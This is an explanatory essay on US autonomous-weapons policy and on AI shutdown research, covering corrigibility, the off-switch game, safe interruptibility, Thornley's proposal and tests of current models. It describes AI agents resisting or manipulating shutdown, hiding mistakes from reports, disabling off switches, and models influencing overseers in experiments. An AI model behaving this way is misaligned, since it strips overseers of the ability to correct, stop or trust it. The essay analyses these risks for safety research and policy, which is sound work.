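Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, refused to let the Department use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The Department rejected those conditions on 27 February. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the Department's treatment of the company in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions".

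Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) presented the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The dispute alone does not prove this, because a contract without Anthropic's conditions would still have been subject to the directive. But the refusal had been a safeguard that the Department could not waive by itself, and the "any lawful use" term removes such safeguards.

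The dispute also draws attention to the fact that the governable principle does not specify who should be able to switch a system off. If a model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier may be able to disable it. A commander who depended on the model during a battle would probably see that as a danger rather than a safeguard.

### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which required the Department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. Basumallik and colleagues quote the memorandum's aim of adopting AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Improved off switches would serve the first aim, but officials might well see the senior review as one of those barriers.

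Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. He asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly-fire incidents, and warned that an adversary might trigger accidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. He added that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace if an accident harmed an ally.

The deadline fell on 3 September. No revised text was public by early December, so the 2023 directive appears to remain in force. The Department could have changed it without publishing the new version, although a 2023 law requires it to brief Congress's defense committees within 30 days of any change. If a new version drops the paragraph that quotes the AI principles, the governable principle would lose its strongest basis in weapons policy.

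The Department is preparing to use far more of these weapons. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to reach initial operational capability by October 2027.

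### Congress's steps

Congress has mostly asked for information. The defense act for fiscal year 2025 requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act also requires the Department to notify the defense committees within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements, with an unclassified account of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that this provision does not require another notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

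The drafts for 2027 go further. The House draft would give the Department a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify who is responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would write much of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association reported that it would require weapons to have methods for intervention or termination and a fail-safe that enables manual control. This requirement comes close to the guarantee that Danny Hillis sought from the Defense Innovation Board in 2019. The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which would give engineers evidence that individual programs cannot collect alone.

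The Senate draft would still allow autonomous weapons. It urges the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its only categorical ban covers the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It relies on the Department's operational test office to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft also leaves unclear whether the directive's waiver would remain in force.

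The House passed its own bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no compromise text with the Senate.

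## Whether a system will accept being switched off

The rules for weapons largely assume that a system stops once the order reaches it. Danny Hillis doubted this at the Board's 2019 meeting because he had watched programs find ways around his rules. AI safety researchers study the same concern in AI agents, which are programs that choose a series of actions in pursuit of a goal, such as moving supplies to a base. They call an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown "corrigibility".

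### Corrigibility and governability

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four conditions. A corrigible agent:

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop it, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

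All four are about how the agent itself behaves. Governability is a property of a larger arrangement that includes the operator, the display and the radio link, and neither property guarantees the other.

A drone whose software obeys every order to stop is corrigible, but nobody can stop it if an enemy jams its radio link. Changing the drone's goals would not fix this, though a better radio might. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) defined a variant of corrigibility that they call "shutdown instructability", under which an agent follows instructions to shut down without improperly influencing the person who gives them. Their model separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. For example, an agent might obey while another program it launched earlier keeps running.

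Suppose a supply agent has an off switch that testers have pressed a hundred times without a failure. The agent has learned that operators switch it off after bad reports, so it leaves its mistakes out of the reports, and operators see no reason to press the switch. This system arguably satisfies the Department's clause on disengaging, even though the agent is hiding the failures that the principle also requires people to be able to detect. To find the problem, testers would have to compare the agent's reports with records it cannot edit, because testing the switch again would not reveal it.

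### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

Nobody has to program a survival instinct for an agent to resist being turned off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version of the argument is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The longer version has five premises:

1. The agent chooses whichever action it expects to advance its goal most.
2. It can advance that goal further while running than while switched off.
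3. It understands that people may switch it off, and it has some way to make this less likely.
4. Interfering costs the goal less than the agent expects to gain by it.
5. Nothing else in its goals counts against interfering.

If all five conditions hold, the agent will interfere with the shutdown. The second condition is true of a wide range of goals, including good ones, since an agent meant to deliver medicine can't do so after it is shut down. The third condition excludes a lot of military software, such as a program that schedules truck repairs and has no representation of its own off switch. Soares and colleagues agreed that simple programs are easy to shut down. They expected trouble only from agents with enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the switch or manipulating the people who control it.

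The first premise may not fit today's language models, which learn from text and further training and need not pursue any single goal consistently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) concentrates on the fifth premise. An agent can have several goals, one of which may be to respect what people want. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it when told to. Likewise, an agent could generally prefer to keep working but prefer to stop when asked. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing would do harm.

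Thorstad disputes the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. A defense program has to worry about much smaller failures, such as a drone that ignores a recall order for ten minutes and destroys the wrong truck.

Some researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with theorems. Thorstad examines one by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Under one such goal, shutting down may be best in some new situation. Swapping the value of being off with the value of a state the agent can keep returning to turns that goal into one under which staying on is best, provided the agent cares enough about the future. When there are many such states, the goals that favor staying on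 far outnumber the others.

The weak point is the assumption of equal likelihood. Thorstad objects that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if no albino snake appeared in its training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects similarly to an earlier theorem, arguing that facts about most rearrangements of an agent's values reveal little about how that agent will behave. Training could also favor obedience directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that agents may come to treat human override as a drawback, but accepts that rewarding deference and penalizing shutdown-avoidance could plausibly make corrigibility stable. The danger would then lie in situations where what the system learned doesn't carry over. War produces many situations unlike anything in training, so this is less reassuring for a weapon than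 for an office assistant.

### Rewarding an agent for shutting down

Soares and colleagues wanted a scoring rule under which an agent shuts down on command, neither prevents nor causes the command, builds only agents that also obey it, and otherwise does its job. They showed that simply giving the agent points for shutting down when someone presses the button can fail in two opposite ways.

In an invented example, finishing a job is worth 100 points and the operator has a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can manipulate the operator to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. After either manipulation, finishing the job is worth only 95 points. The table gives the agent's expected score.

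| Points for shutting down | Leave the operator alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 150 | 125 | 100.5 | 144.5 |

If shutdown earns the agent 20 points, it does best by preventing the operator from pressing the shutdown button, while at 150 it does best by provoking the operator to press it, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. At 100 points the agent leaves the operator alone, but a change in the job's value can alter that. If the job becomes worth 120 and shutdown still earns 100, preventing the press scores 113.5, compared with 110 for doing nothing.

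Adding penalties for deception doesn't solve this, because the agent still gains by finding a form of manipulation that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues compared the approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) later proved that no single reward total can meet all five of their criteria across the broad class of environments it considers. It proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after the safety rewards are settled. But under a strict order, a trivial gain in safety would outweigh any gain for the mission unless designers set a threshold.

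### Learning without resisting interruption

A narrower problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. If operators repeatedly interrupt the agent, they can distort what it learns. The Defense Innovation Board cited research on this problem in its supporting document.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. Another robot might learn to disable its off button. A safely interruptible agent does neither, because it eventually learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt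 it again.

Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property. It estimates the future reward from each action in each situation. After every step, it updates the estimate using the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next, even if an operator forces a different action. A similar method, Sarsa, instead uses the value of the action actually taken next.

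Suppose the best next action is worth 10, a forced stop is worth 0, there is no immediate reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. Q-learning updates toward 9 whether or not the operator intervenes. Sarsa updates toward 9 when the system is left alone and toward 0 when it is stopped, so if the operator stops it half the time, the estimate settles around 4.5. Sarsa so learns to avoid places where operators intervene. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by having Sarsa update with an action drawn from the uninterrupted policy.

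Their guarantee depends on letting the agent sometimes ignore the button while it is learning. A learning agent has to explore, and constant interruption could prevent it from ever discovering what lies beyond a certain point. Under one permitted schedule, the chance of ignoring the button can be as high as 10% after 100 visits to a situation and 1% after 10,000. A commander would hardly accept that from a weapon in service. Designers can avoid the problem by finishing the training before adding the interruption mechanism, but then the guarantee doesn't cover further learning in the field.

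Researchers later extended the idea to several agents that learn together, which is harder because stopping one agent changes what the others experience. If operators often halt the lead truck in a convoy at a certain bridge, the truck behind may learn to avoid the bridge even though operators have never halted that truck.

Safe interruptibility concerns how interruptions affect learning, and it does not cover every agent that can reason about its off switch. An agent that reads its own manual could work out that a technician can turn it off, and plan around the technician without ever having been interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong proved that even an idealized agent, able to learn any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. But they model an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behavior, so it does not appear as part of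 the task. They also assume that the designers have given the agent the correct reward, whereas the governable principle matters most when the designers have made a mistake.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explores why an agent would want to keep its off switch. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

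Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A perfect overseer would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so leaving the switch alone and deferring to the overseer is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The gain comes from the information in the human's decision, so a switch triggered at random would provide no gain.

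Real overseers make mistakes. If this one is right with probability p, a good action goes ahead with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p. Deferring is then worth 6p − 4(1 − p), or 10p − 4, which exceeds the 2 the robot gets by bypassing the overseer only when p is above 0.6. Deferring is worth 5 if the overseer is right 90% of the time, but only 1 if the overseer is right half the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

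The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the overseer must be for deferring to make sense. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9, while deferring to an overseer who is right 90% of the time is worth 8.5. With equal gains and losses, a robot that favors acting should defer only if the overseer is right more often than the robot expects to be. This is troubling because image classifiers can be confident and wrong. A robot with a badly inflated confidence score would bypass a competent officer because it would calculate that acting on its own gives a better result.

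Designers could make the robot less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a fine balance between uncertainty and usefulness. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that the robot needs some uncertainty to leave its switch working when the human is imperfectly rational. Uncertainty alone is not enough, as the case of the overseer who is right half the time shows.

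Even a rational overseer may lack information that the system has. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has code for deleting files, written for either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the assistant has access to the code's version, and only the human can see which version the computer runs. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the human's best policy is to approve on the new version and refuse on the old one, where the wrong code would crash the computer. That policy also blocks old code that would have worked. The pair can do better if the assistant sometimes acts without asking. Military systems often have this problem, because the software has sensor data that the operator cannot see and the operator has orders that are not available to the software. Letting the operator and the software exchange more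 than a yes or no would help, if there is time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another gap. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself.

The most fundamental difficulty is that the robot must be uncertain whether its instructions are right, not just how to carry them out. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent whose programmers told it to maximize people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and study the question carefully, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it would not doubt the mistaken instruction itself.

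### Thornley's proposal

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's approach does not depend on the agent being uncertain about its goals. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In 2024 he proved that, under conditions that seem fairly innocuous, an agent that prefers what happens if it stays on will reliably try to prevent the press, while one that prefers what happens after shutdown will try to cause it.

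Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes dropping one of those conditions, that the agent's preferences are complete. If an agent with complete preferences has no preference between two outcomes, a slight improvement to either one will make the agent choose it. People don't always choose this way. Someone undecided between pistachio and mint ice cream may remain undecided after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even if they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between "lives" of the same length, and none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are. He defines preference by behavior, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

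His example is an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. By resisting shutdown, the agent loses one paperclip but becomes much more likely to run for longer.

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists because resisting has an expected value of 1.8, compared with 1.2 for allowing shutdown. Thornley's agent ignores the chances of each length and compares the options within each column. Allowing shutdown scores higher in both columns, 1 to 0 and 3 to 2, so the agent allows it. The proof applies only when resisting has some downside for the agent.

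The proposal is attractive because the agent in this example lets people switch it off even though it has a terrible goal. Thornley calls it a third line of defence, in case designers fail to align an agent with what people want and also fail to make it averse to resisting shutdown. It covers less than corrigibility, which also requires an agent to accept modification and maintain its safety measures.

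Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train agents to accept being switched off. The agents collected coins on small grids, each with a button that delayed shutdown. They earned less reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time before shutdown, and could not remember their earlier choices, so the best strategy was to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as possible. On grids they had never seen, these agents collected about 74% of the coin value available for the length they had chosen, compared with 64% to 67% for agents with ordinary training. A small language model also learned to vary its choice, picking the longer run in 436 of 1,000 test cases.

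Cullen and colleagues then gave language models a choice in which influencing a human overseer would bring a higher reward but reduce oversight. The model with ordinary training chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and the model with the new training 47%. This is a large improvement, but an off switch is unreliable if the agent undermines it in nearly half of cases. A rate near 50% suggests that the model was choosing at random between running for a short time and running for a long time. Thornley expects more competent agents to avoid this, because they will recognize that either choice could lead to either length of time, as in the paperclip example. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether they do.

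Thorstad objects that agents with Thornley's training can give up too much value. If pressing a button gives an agent time to collect a far more valuable coin, an ordinary agent presses it, while one with this training presses it only about half the time. The loss can be as large as the coin's value. Thornley replies that agents in realistic settings would plan for every possible length of life while treating the chance of each as fixed, much as people might plan if they could not affect their risk of dying. Even so, the definition of shutdown would matter a great deal in a weapon. If it included being shot down, a drone trained this way would not take even a short detour to avoid an air-defense battery.

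The two approaches may be compatible. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a game between a human and an AI assistant and argues for both uncertainty about human wishes and incomplete preferences.

### Evidence from current models

Tests since 2025 have found some AI models resisting shutdown, though much of this may come from unclear instructions. A model told to finish a task and given an ambiguous shutdown notice may prioritize the task. Thorstad reports that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by clarifying the instructions. He also notes that the most comprehensive study did not involve any significant harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of thirteen models.

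This is good news about the models' motives, if they have any, but only partly reassuring for the Department, because operators under fire also give unclear orders. A system that stops only after a carefully worded explanation would be hard to govern in combat, so designers would need a stop command with one fixed meaning and priority over every other instruction.
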